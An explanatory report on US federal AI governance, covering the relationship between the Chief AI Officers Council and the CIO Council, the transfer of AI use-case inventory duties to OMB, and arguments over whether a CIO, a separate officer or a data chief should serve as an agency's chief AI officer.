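# How the Chief AI Officers Council relates to the Federal CIO Council

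## What the two councils are and what each one does

The Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council and the Chief AI Officers (CAIO) Council are standing committees of officials from across the United States government. The CIO Council dates from 1996 and covers all information technology (IT). The CAIO Council first met in December 2023 and covers agencies' own use of artificial intelligence, not the regulation of companies that build it. Both operate under the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, often in numbered memoranda. The councils' work overlaps because AI systems are also IT. Until August 2026, one official led both councils.

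### The officials involved

Agency CIOs predate chief AI officers. The Congressional Research Service, in *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)* (2024), traces the post to the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which required each agency to put a senior official in charge of managing its information. The title of CIO came later. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Information Policy* subchapter, each agency head must designate a CIO who reports directly to them. The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the military departments may each designate their own.

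"Federal CIO" is the common name for the Administrator of OMB's Office of Electronic Government, a presidential appointee whose duties Congress set out in section 3602 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. Together with other OMB offices, the Administrator oversees how agencies plan their IT spending, secure their systems and protect privacy. The Administrator also advises the OMB director on government-wide strategy and leads the CIO Council's activities.

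Agency chief AI officers (CAIOs) currently hold their posts under M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from OMB director Russell Vought. It gave every agency head 60 days to keep or name a CAIO. The CAIO advises the agency head on AI, promotes its use, works with other officials to keep that use legal, maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses and represents the agency on AI councils. The CAIO also oversees high-impact AI, OMB's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. After a written risk assessment, the CAIO may waive an OMB minimum safeguard for such a system, but may not delegate that decision.

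Vought required CAIOs to rank high enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary and other leaders, but not to report directly to the agency head. An agency may give the post to someone who already holds another, such as its CIO, so one person can sit on both councils.

### The CIO Council

President Bill Clinton created the CIO Council in 1996 by Executive Order 13011. Congress wrote it into law in the E-Government Act of 2002, now in section 3603 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. OMB's deputy director for management chairs the council, though the Federal CIO leads its work on the deputy director's behalf. The core members are the CIOs of the large departments and agencies (traditionally 24) covered by the Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act. The council also includes the CIOs of the CIA, Army, Navy and Air Force and the head of OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. The chair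 may add any other federal employee.

Members of the Chief Information Officers Council choose a vice chair for a renewable one-year term. In June 2026 the council's *Leadership & Members* page listed David Shive, the CIO of the General Services Administration (GSA), as vice chair. GSA also provides the council's administrative support.

Congress designated the council the "principal interagency forum" for improving how agencies design, acquire, develop, modernize, use, operate and share information resources. It gave the council seven functions:

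1. developing recommendations for the OMB director on government-wide policies for managing information resources;
2. sharing experience, best practices and new approaches;
3. helping the Federal CIO to identify, develop and coordinate projects that span several agencies;
4. promoting common measures of how well agencies manage information resources;
5. working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal CIO on recommendations for IT standards;
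6. working with the Office of Personnel Management on hiring, training, job classification and professional development;
7. working with the Archivist of the United States on how information management can meet the requirements of federal records law.

The council must also consult regularly with state, local and tribal governments. Congress set no end date, and the code records no amendment to the section since 2002.

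The seven functions do not include AI by name, but they are broad enough to cover it, and the council does deal with it. Carter Farmer, CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), has said the council is reusing AI work already under way across government, as Will and Alder (2026) reported in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO*.

### The CAIO Council

The CAIO Council has been founded twice, first under President Joe Biden. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). OMB first convened the council on December 12, 2023, according to *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023), a notice from the law firm Akin. OMB served as chair, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) served as vice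 chair.

Some accounts say the Chief AI Officers Council was created in 2024. The trade publication MeriTalk took that year from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The earlier date has better support, because Biden's order is from October 2023 and Akin's notice is dated the day of the meeting. The later year may reflect M-24-10, the OMB memorandum on agency AI use issued in March 2024.

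In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, the council's founding document. M-24-10 stayed in place until April 3, 2025, when Vought replaced it with M-25-21. The new memo committed OMB to convening a Chief AI Officer Council within 90 days, by July 2. Later in July, MeriTalk could find no announcement that the council had reconvened, and OMB did not answer its question about the council's status. By July 2026, the council had a public website that listed its member agencies.

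Under M-25-21, the OMB director chairs the Chief AI Officers Council or designates a senior OMB official to do so. The members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of OSTP, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and any other agency the chair picks. The new charter has no vice chair, a position OSTP held in 2023.

The council is meant to coordinate how agencies develop and use AI, including by helping them comply with M-25-21, and to develop and promote shared templates, technical resources and good examples. It is also meant to advance the AI principles in Executive Order 13960, which Trump issued in 2020. Its work does not cover AI in national security systems, although the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, is a member. The council expires on April 3, 2030, five years after the memorandum, unless the OMB director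 extends it.

| | CIO Council | CAIO Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | E-Government Act of 2002 (44 U.S.C. 3603); originally an executive order of 1996 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 of 2025; originally Executive Order 14110 of 2023 |
| Chair | OMB's deputy director for management, with the Federal CIO leading the work | OMB director, or a senior OMB official of the director's choice |
| Main members | CIOs of CFO Act agencies, the CIA and the military departments | CAIOs of CFO Act agencies; OSTP; Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
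| Subject | Federal information resources in general | AI in agency programs and operations, except national security systems |
| Main tasks | Recommendations to OMB, shared practice, joint projects, work on standards and staffing | Coordination, help with compliance, shared templates and resources |
| Expiry | None | April 3, 2030, unless the OMB director extends it |

### What follows from a statute and from a memorandum

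Only Congress can lawfully abolish the CIO Council or rewrite its functions, though an administration could neglect it. The CAIO Council is less secure because an OMB director can end it, merge it with another body or change its membership by issuing a new memorandum, and it lapses in 2030 if nobody acts. In early 2025, Trump revoked the order behind the council, and more than two months passed before OMB provided for a new council. The arrangement also lets OMB give the council new work without waiting for legislation.

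The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council appears to be based on executive action rather than a statute, although Congress has legislated on federal AI use. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue the memorandum, and Vought cited acts of Congress as the basis for the agencies' compliance plans and AI inventories. In the passage on the council, he cited only Executive Order 13960. In July 2026, the council's *About CAIOC* page referred to OMB memoranda but to no statute establishing the council.

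Neither council can tell an agency what to do, whether or not a statute establishes it. The CIO Council recommends, shares, assists and promotes. Under section 3603, it promotes common measures and offers recommendations on IT standards, but NIST develops those standards and the Secretary of Commerce promulgates them. In a handbook for CIOs, the council describes a larger role than section 3603 supports, in which it and the Federal CIO set the standards for measuring the success of all agency programs.

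OMB sets binding requirements in M-25-21, which Vought addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. An agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that does not meet the minimum safeguards, unless its CAIO has waived them, and it must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. Every two years until 2036, it must also send OMB either a compliance plan or a written statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. The CAIO Council can help agencies with this work. The memo also preserves the authorities officials hold under other laws and policies, so agency CIOs lost no statutory power when OMB re-created the council.

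### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies, on July 23, 2025. According to MeriTalk, the plan proposed giving the CAIO Council formal status as the main place for agencies to work together on adopting AI. In April, Vought had similarly written that the council was the primary interagency body for coordinating AI.

Under a newer instruction, agencies were to use the CAIO Council to start "strategic coordination and collaboration" with six other councils: the President's Management Council, the Chief Data Officer Council, the CIO Council, the Interagency Council on Statistical Policy, the Chief Human Capital Officer Council and the Federal Privacy Council. The White House therefore treated the CIO Council as one of several partners on AI adoption, on the same level as the councils for personnel and privacy.

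A policy plan cannot amend a statute, however, so the CIO Council remains the principal forum for information resources. An agency that wants to buy an AI system has a question for both councils. Neither section 3603 nor the passage of M-25-21 on the CAIO Council contains a rule for dividing such questions between them.

### Barbaccia's two titles and the succession

In practice, Gregory Barbaccia linked the two councils. He became Federal CIO in January 2025 and also became federal chief AI officer that July, an appointment OMB confirmed to MeriTalk. He was the first federal chief AI officer, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August*.

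The CAIO Council's website does not make clear whether the position of chair went with the title of Federal CIO or federal chief AI officer. The *About CAIOC* page names the Federal CIO as chair. The *Leadership & Members* page names the federal chief AI officer, but the only leader it lists is Barbaccia, with the title of Federal CIO. M-25-21 does not settle the question, because it allows the OMB director to designate any senior OMB official as chair.

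Although the discrepancy made no difference while Barbaccia held both titles, it matters for a successor. A new Federal CIO takes over the work of the CIO Council by law, but chairs the CAIO Council only if the OMB director chooses.

Barbaccia's last day was August 31, 2026, and he returned to the data company Palantir. OMB confirmed his departure but did not say who would act in either post. On September 30, Will and Alder reported, citing several unnamed sources, that the White House had picked Farmer as the next Federal CIO. OMB did not respond to their request for comment. The report was probably right about the selection, because Barbaccia welcomed the choice on the record and the EPA had advertised its CIO post two days before it was published.

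As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether Farmer had taken office or who the federal chief AI officer was. The report of Farmer's selection does not mention the chief AI officer title. It is therefore uncertain who now chairs the CAIO Council, or whether one person still leads both councils.

### The "super intelligence" order

The CAIO Council's name may also change. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the change applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other nonstatutory writing, as far as the law permits. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems.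 Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. Trump also gave his science and technology assistant until November 28 to propose legislative language, including possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes.

The State Department extended the new wording to official titles in October, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. On November 13, the Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Compliance is patchy, however, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both the old and new terms appeared on department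 websites in December.

The CAIO Council has no known new name. Its web pages used the old name in July 2026, but that was before the order. The name "Chief AI Officer Council" can probably stay in M-25-21 because that document already exists. OMB could still rename the council at any time, since no statute appears to set its name.

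## How AI inventories and AI policy moved from the CIO Council to OMB

Before the CAIO Council existed, the CIO Council's one significant formal job in federal AI was to set the rules for the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. OMB took over that job in stages between 2022 and 2024. From the start, OMB was responsible for policy on how agencies may use AI, so that responsibility did not move.

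### The 2020 order

On December 3, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020). The order set out nine principles for agencies' use of AI and, in section 5, required each agency to prepare a yearly inventory of its current and planned uses. The CIO Council had 60 days to publish the "criteria, format, and mechanisms" for these inventories.

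Agencies then had 180 days to prepare their first inventories. After completing an inventory, an agency had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it, as far as practicable and lawful. It also had 120 days to plan how to correct or retire any AI that did not comply with the order. Trump directed agencies to coordinate the sharing through the CIO Council and the Chief Data Officer Council. The inventories excluded classified and sensitive uses, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research and development, and AI inside common products such as word processors.

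Trump gave the policy work to OMB, which had 180 days under section 4 to post a roadmap of the AI guidance it intended to write. Later that month, Congress also gave OMB a deadline in the AI in Government Act, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, a copy of the notes to the U.S. Code. OMB's director had 270 days, until September 2021, to send agencies a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. OMB did not issue that memorandum, M-24-10, until March 2024. In the meantime, agencies had inventory guidance from the CIO Council but no dedicated OMB policy on AI use.

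### What GAO found in the early inventories

The CIO Council published its *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* in 2021 and issued further guidance in 2023. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how well agencies had followed the rules. Its audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered the 23 large civilian agencies and their fiscal year 2022 inventories.

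Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Most of the uses were planned, and about 200 were in operation. Five agencies gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage or no indication of whether the agency could release the entry. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

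Publication was also uneven. The trade publication FedScoop found that the inventories of NASA and the Office of Personnel Management seemed not to have been added to the government's central list on AI.gov until the morning of August 16, 2023. NASA told FedScoop it had submitted its inventory to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

These findings mainly show weak compliance by agencies, not bad guidance from the Council. They also show the limits of the arrangement, because the Council could define a complete inventory but could not make an agency produce one. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, and told 15 of them to correct their inventories. It published the audit on December 12, 2023, the day the CAIO Council first met. By then, Congress had given the inventory duty to OMB, so the audit cannot explain that decision.

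### The Advancing American AI Act

The Advancing American AI Act became law on December 23, 2022. Under section 7225, OMB's director must require each agency head to prepare and maintain an AI inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public. The Department of Defense is exempt. In setting this requirement, the director must consult the CIO Council, the Chief Data Officer Council and any other interagency bodies the director considers appropriate.

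Congress gave the CIO Council a smaller role in sharing AI inventories than Trump had. His order required agencies to coordinate the sharing through the CIO and Chief Data Officer Councils, while the act lets them use either of those councils, the councils for chief financial officers and chief acquisition officers, or another body. The act also requires the OMB director to consider input from the CIO Council, among other groups, when writing AI guidance for agencies.

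The statutory inventory duty is temporary. OMB's director had 60 days to start requiring inventories and must keep requiring them for five years. GAO gives the starting deadline as February 23, 2023, so the requirement ends in February 2028. Unless Congress renews the section, the CIO Council will then lose its statutory right to be consulted on inventories. Executive documents would still require agencies to compile them, but a president or OMB director could change those documents without Congress.

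Agencies still took their detailed rules from CIO Council guidance in 2023, after the act had made OMB's director legally responsible for the inventories.

### Biden's order and the 2024 instructions

President Biden transferred the drafting of inventory guidance from the CIO Council to OMB in section 10.1 of Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order that also provided for the CAIO Council. He directed OMB's director to issue inventory instructions every year and authorized the director to "update or replace" the CIO Council's guidance under section 5 of Trump's order. He did not repeal section 5 itself.

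For general AI policy, Biden required OMB to consult the new council and coordinate with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but gave the CIO Council no role in that clause. The OMB officials explaining the draft policy were still close to the CIO Council. Martorana, the Federal CIO, and Stosz, the AI director in that office, published *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know About OMB's Draft AI Policy* (2023) on the CIO Council's website, but said that OMB would share the next draft with the new council.

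In M-24-10, its final policy, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB expanded what agencies had to report in their inventories. OMB issued the detailed rules on August 14 in *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). It stated that this guidance "supersedes" the inventory guidance issued under section 5. It also described the new guidance as providing the "criteria, format, and mechanisms" for reporting, the same words Trump had used for the CIO Council's assignment. OMB told agencies to coordinate the sharing of AI uses through the CAIO Council and other interagency bodies as appropriate.

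This completed the formal handover, but the practical change may have been smaller. The Federal CIO leads the CIO Council's work, and the Federal CIO's office handled AI policy within OMB, so some of the same staff may have worked on the rules before and after the change.

### Whether section 5 is still in force

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed OMB's express authority to replace the Council's guidance. In a new order (Federal Register, 2025), he also told senior advisers to review all policies and other actions taken under Biden's order. He did not return the inventory rules to the CIO Council. In M-25-21, issued that April, Vought wrote that OMB would provide detailed instructions on the inventory and its scope.

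Section 5 of the 2020 order appears to remain in force. Vought relied on the order throughout his memo, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the section's yearly inventory as a duty of agencies as of July 2025. OMB also cited the order as a basis for its 2025 reporting instructions.

That gives the CIO Council little to do. It had a single 60-day deadline to set the criteria, which it completed in 2021, and section 5 does not require it to issue new ones each year. The sharing provision applies to every yearly inventory, so the Council still has a formal role in coordinating the sharing. It also keeps its right to be consulted under the 2022 act. Neither role lets it control what agencies report.

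### One inventory cycle

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the 2025 cycle. OMB did not publish it, but FedScoop obtained a copy independently. Alder, a FedScoop reporter, noted that the government had posted the guidance online in earlier years, which let the public check deadlines and reporting criteria.

1. **OMB sends instructions to agencies.** These define an AI use case, the exclusions and the information agencies must supply. Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories.
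2. **The agency compiles its list.** The CAIO is responsible for maintaining it. It covers uses in development, in pilots, in operation and recently retired, whether the agency built the AI or bought it. If in doubt, the agency should include a use.
3. **The agency groups routine uses.** OMB lists 20 common types, such as summarizing reports, generating code and sorting email, that an agency can report collectively. It must still report any high-impact use individually.
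4. **The agency submits the inventory to OMB.** The deadline was December 22, 2025. The form has up to 23 fields for each individual use, plus nine questions about risk management for high-impact AI in full operation. OMB then reviews the submission with the agency.
5. **The agency publishes its own version.** It had until January 28, 2026, to post a machine-readable file on its website. It may withhold information that is exempt from disclosure by law, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.
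6. **The agency publishes its waivers.** By April 3, 2026, it had to post a summary of every waiver its CAIO had granted from OMB's safeguards, with the reasons. April 3 was also the deadline for putting the safeguards in place for high-impact AI.
7. **OMB combines the inventories.** The government-wide list is a public repository, the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

This process includes no step for either council. An agency that does not use AI notifies OMB through an Office of the Federal CIO mailbox, and CAIOs report waivers directly to OMB. The instructions do not mention consulting the CIO Council, though OMB could have done so without recording it there.

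### How many uses agencies have reported

The government-wide AI inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses as of December 16, 2024, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies identified 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. OMB gave agencies up to an extra year to meet its risk management requirements for 206 of those. Agencies most often needed the time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work to reduce emerging risks.

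GAO's count of about 1,200 AI uses in fiscal year 2022 came from 20 large civilian agencies. The 2024 list covered a wider group and followed more demanding instructions, so the increase does not measure growth precisely, and some of it may reflect better reporting. In the 2025 list, an agency can now report a common use once even if many of its offices have it, so a simple count of entries could understate how widely agencies use AI.

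### Who does what now

| Task | Under the 2020 order | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on agencies' use of AI | OMB | OMB |
| Inventory criteria and format | CIO Council | OMB |
| Coordinating the sharing of inventories | CIO Council and Chief Data Officer Council | Still those councils under the 2020 order; OMB assigned the task to the CAIO Council in 2024 and to no council in its 2025 instructions |
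| Required templates for AI strategies and compliance plans | Not assigned | OMB |
| Other shared templates, technical resources and good examples | Not assigned | CAIO Council |

OMB gained the most from the handover, since it both writes the inventory rules and receives the results. The CAIO Council received supporting work, such as helping agencies comply and working on templates, though OMB provides the templates agencies must use. In its 2025 report, GAO identified ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI, and neither council was among them. But GAO listed convening the CAIO Council as one of OMB's duties, so the omission does not mean the council was inactive.

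The CIO Council kept its general role of sharing information about technology, including AI. Its website hosted OMB's 2024 inventory instructions and that year's combined list. On September 26, 2025, the Council posted a notice about listening sessions at which OMB would ask companies about AI transparency and auditable risk management. OMB led the sessions, and the Council only publicized them.

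Farmer's June 2026 remarks about the Council's reuse of existing AI projects are better evidence of its own work. Will and Alder reported that he told other officials there was no need to "be a trailblazer" on something agencies had already done 20 times. Such reuse fits the Council's statutory function of sharing experience and best practices, and it does not depend on control of the inventories. It also overlaps with the CAIO Council's task of promoting good examples.

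### The October 2026 task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead…*. It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

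The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, not to OMB.

The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, 2026) also suggests an interest in regulation, which is outside both councils' remit. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

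The Associated Press' account of the task force does not mention either council. Clayton's office has a seat on the CAIO Council, as do Michael's and Kupor's agencies, but those seats do not give the council a role in the task force.

Neither council had been in charge of national AI strategy, so the task force did not take it from them. In January 2025, Trump had assigned the AI Action Plan to White House advisers, working with OMB's director and other officials. Clayton's group could still make recommendations on agencies' own use of AI, but OMB remains responsible for the inventories and the memoranda that bind agencies.

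## Three views on who should lead AI in an agency

OMB requires every agency to have a CAIO but has never said which official should hold the role. Some officials and researchers favor the CIO, who has authority over technology; others want a dedicated AI officer; and others would rely on the people who run the agency's data and programs.

### The appointment rule

Under M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum, a large agency's CAIO had to belong to the Senior Executive Service or hold an equivalent rank. In other agencies, the minimum was GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale. In M-25-21, Vought kept the rule for large agencies and lowered the minimum for the others to GS-14. Both memos allow an agency head to choose an existing official with significant AI expertise. Vought's examples were the CIO, the chief technology officer and the chief data officer (CDO), who is legally responsible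 for managing the agency's data.

Agencies have a lot of room to decide what counts as expertise. In *From Policy to Practice*, Petrosyan and Akinwumi (2024) pointed out that M-24-10 set no requirements for education, training or years of experience. They work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and looked up the backgrounds of 16 CAIOs. They estimated that the Federal Housing Finance Agency's CAIO had 17 years of experience in AI or technology and the Energy Department's had four.

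M-24-10 gave CAIOs 21 duties: ten on coordinating AI use, four on promoting it and seven on managing its risks. Vought reduced the list to ten. Besides advising the agency head and keeping the inventory, the CAIO now helps prepare the workforce for AI, sees that the agency shares its AI code and data, and gives advice on AI investments. The CAIO must also set up processes to identify high-impact AI systems, monitor them and have each one independently reviewed before an official accepts its risks. The new list omits a 2024 duty to promote equity in AI governance and another to help other officials weigh AI risks when they decide whether a system may operate.

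Each large agency must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the CAIO is vice-chair. The members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so these offices are represented whoever the CAIO is. An agency may use an existing board for this.

The CAIO's strongest power is to waive safeguards for high-impact AI. The CAIO may do this only if applying a safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO must coordinate with other relevant officials but does not need their consent, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The CAIO can also exempt a small, short pilot from the safeguards, and can overrule a colleague who decides that a system is not high-impact.

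### The case for the CIO

When they led federal IT and AI policy at OMB, Martorana and Stosz wrote that AI is software. It therefore goes through processes that CIOs already run. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 made agency CIOs responsible for much of the buying and management of IT. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) of 2014 gave CIOs in large civilian agencies more authority, including a significant role in IT budget decisions. It generally requires the CIO's approval, or a governance process that includes the CIO, before an agency signs an IT contract. Separate information security law and OMB policy also give CIOs security duties.

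A CAIO has no comparable powers over money, since none of the ten duties in M-25-21 includes approving a budget or a contract. The CAIO advises the agency head and the chief financial officer on AI investments and supports efforts to track AI spending. Vought told agencies to allocate appropriate resources to the work, but a memorandum cannot appropriate money. A CAIO who holds no other post therefore depends on officials who control budgets, usually including the CIO.

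A separate office could also duplicate reviews. Kevin Walsh, a director of IT and cybersecurity at GAO, said at a MeriTalk event in autumn 2024 that setting up what was almost a new silo would be hard. He warned against making CAIOs "just another bureaucratic checkpoint". Vought told agencies to use existing processes for AI governance whenever possible, to avoid adding bureaucracy.

Smaller agencies may have little choice but to combine posts, as Taka Ariga argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*. Ariga, who was CAIO, CDO and director of enterprise data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management, said that limits on legal authority or headcount can make it impractical to add another senior executive. His argument supports combining posts in general, so it would apply equally to a CDO or a CIO taking on the CAIO role.

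Walsh also observed that agencies will get much of their AI inside other technology tools, so it may be unclear which purchases count as AI acquisitions. He did not use this point to argue for the CIO, but it supports the CIO's case. A CIO who reviews all IT purchases is better placed to notice that AI than a CAIO who sees only the purchases labeled as AI.

The best reply is that the CIO's traditional reviews were designed for different risks. Martorana and Stosz distinguished the security and privacy risks of an information system from the risks of using AI to make or inform a decision, such as the risk that the decision is unsafe, unfair, unlawful or not open to scrutiny. A benefits system could be secure and still reject eligible people. Martorana and Stosz expected CAIOs to do work that CIOs, CDOs and chief technology officers were not meant to cover, such as reducing algorithmic discrimination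 and giving people a way to appeal when government AI harms them.

Under M-25-21, an official's acceptance of the risk of an AI use does not replace the system's security authorization. An agency that makes its CIO the CAIO still has to do both reviews, so combining the roles reduces the work of coordination more than the work of review.

A CIO may also lack the time, or the standing with colleagues, to do the second kind of review well. Eric Hysen, who was both CIO and CAIO of the Department of Homeland Security, told Axios in May 2024 that AI took up more than half his time. Former agency CIOs told GAO (2022) that they had found it hard to collaborate meaningfully with other executives. That is a problem for AI governance, which depends on lawyers, civil rights staff and program managers.

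### The case for a separate officer

Much of a CAIO's work is not technical. Petrosyan and Akinwumi matched each of the 21 duties in M-24-10 to the expertise it required. The duties often called for applied knowledge of AI, but they also often called for expertise in risk management, law and policy, workforce development and civil rights. One duty was to work with privacy and civil rights officials to identify AI that affected people's rights or safety. A career in IT management does not necessarily prepare someone for this.

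Walsh was as doubtful about combined posts as he was about new silos. He asked, "Is a part-time chief AI officer really going to cut the mustard" when the job may involve keeping unsuitable AI out of an agency? He also worried that some CAIOs reported to officials too junior for the CAIOs to have influence. He said CIOs had once faced a similar problem and had gained a say in senior decisions largely because of the FITARA scorecard, which grades agencies on how they manage IT. By that comparison, the CAIO's current weakness is a reason to strengthen the post, and it would be premature to fold it into the CIO's job.

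Combining the CIO and CAIO roles can also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a CIO approves the contract for a high-impact system, and testing then shows that the system cannot meet one of OMB's safeguards on schedule. If the CIO is also the CAIO, they decide whether to waive the safeguard. Stopping the system would expose the purchase as a mistake, so they have a reason to find that the safeguard is an unacceptable impediment and waive it. OMB does not have to approve the waiver in advance. A separate CAIO would not have this reason to grant the waiver, because someone else approved the purchase.

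This argument is sound but incomplete, because a separate CAIO has a conflict too. Under M-25-21, CAIOs are supposed to champion their agencies' AI goals and promote adoption, and they also decide on waivers. An agency head who wants more AI may judge the CAIO by how much of it the agency uses. Taking the CIO out of the decision therefore removes only one of two incentives to be lenient. Requiring the consent of someone with no duty to promote AI, such as the general counsel or the senior civil rights official, would be a more complete remedy. The existing checks, including the published reasons and the yearly certification, apply whether or not the posts are combined.

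A separate title does not give an officer authority, either. Ariga, discussing combined posts in the GovCIO Media & Research article, warned of titles that "exist more for optics than impactful outcomes". The warning applies at least as well to a new officer with no budget and a small staff.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress has considered establishing the CAIO role in law. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023), or AI LEAD Act, in July 2023. It would have required a CAIO in every agency and written the CAIO Council into statute. Representatives Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, introduced a House version in June 2024, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). Peters reported an amended Senate text (2024) from committee that September.

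The amended text would have made the CAIO considerably stronger than OMB's memos do:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | AI LEAD Act, amended Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the CAIO hold another post? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agency must describe the other duties to Congress |
| Minimum rank in large agencies | Senior Executive Service or equivalent | Same | Executive above GS-15 or equivalent |
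| Role on the agency's AI board | Vice-chair | Vice-chair | Chair |
| Role in AI budgets | Advises the chief financial officer | Advises the agency head and chief financial officer | "Significant role" in all AI budget decisions |
| Power to waive safeguards | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The bill's budget clause closely follows the one for CIOs in FITARA, but the bill would not give CAIOs the same power over contracts. CAIOs would also have to review AI systems already in use for potential harm and write guidance on uses their agencies should avoid. The CAIO Council would oversee agencies' compliance with government-wide requirements, a firmer role than it has now, which is to coordinate and help.

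The bill would not require a separate officer. The 2023 text would have had agencies "hire or designate" a CAIO, and the amended text uses only "designate". Under the clause headed "Full-time employee", agencies would choose, where practicable, someone who is already a full-time employee of the agency. That person would not have to work full time on AI, so a CIO would qualify. The duty to tell Congress about a CAIO's other responsibilities also shows that the drafters expected some CAIOs to have them.

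The arrangement would also have been temporary, although ExecutiveGov described the House version as creating a permanent role. Under the amended Senate text, OMB would have had up to five years to issue a new directive on AI leadership, and the act would have lapsed 90 days after that. GAO would have reported within two years on how effective the CAIOs were, giving OMB some evidence for the directive.

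Neither version became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. On April 27, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included nearly the same provisions in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to Lieu's office (2026). One change in the House text (2026) is that its definition of "artificial intelligence system" excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. Those products would still be IT, so they would remain the CIO's concern.

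The House referred the bill to seven committees. In early September 2026, the legislation tracker LegiScan (2026) still listed it as pending in the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A different AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would set legal standards for AI products, according to AIP's FYI (2025), a science policy news service.

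### The case for data and program leaders

The quality of an agency's records limits any AI system that relies on them. Nick Hart, president of the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes better use of government data, told GovCIO Media & Research that smaller agencies can benefit from putting one person in charge of both data and AI. This removes a coordination problem that can slow decisions, and it means that the person deciding whether to adopt AI understands the quality and governance of the data it needs.

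Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey*, conducted with the Data Foundation, recommends that agencies start with clear ownership of data, consistent definitions, strong privacy and security controls, and records of where data came from. CDOs could set these standards across an agency, and 64% of those surveyed were already "very" or "completely" involved in setting data governance policies for AI.

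The Defense Department went further in 2022 and combined its data, AI and digital service organizations into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, now the Super Intelligence Office. This model is attractive because the people who prepare data, build AI tools and support their use answer to the same leader.

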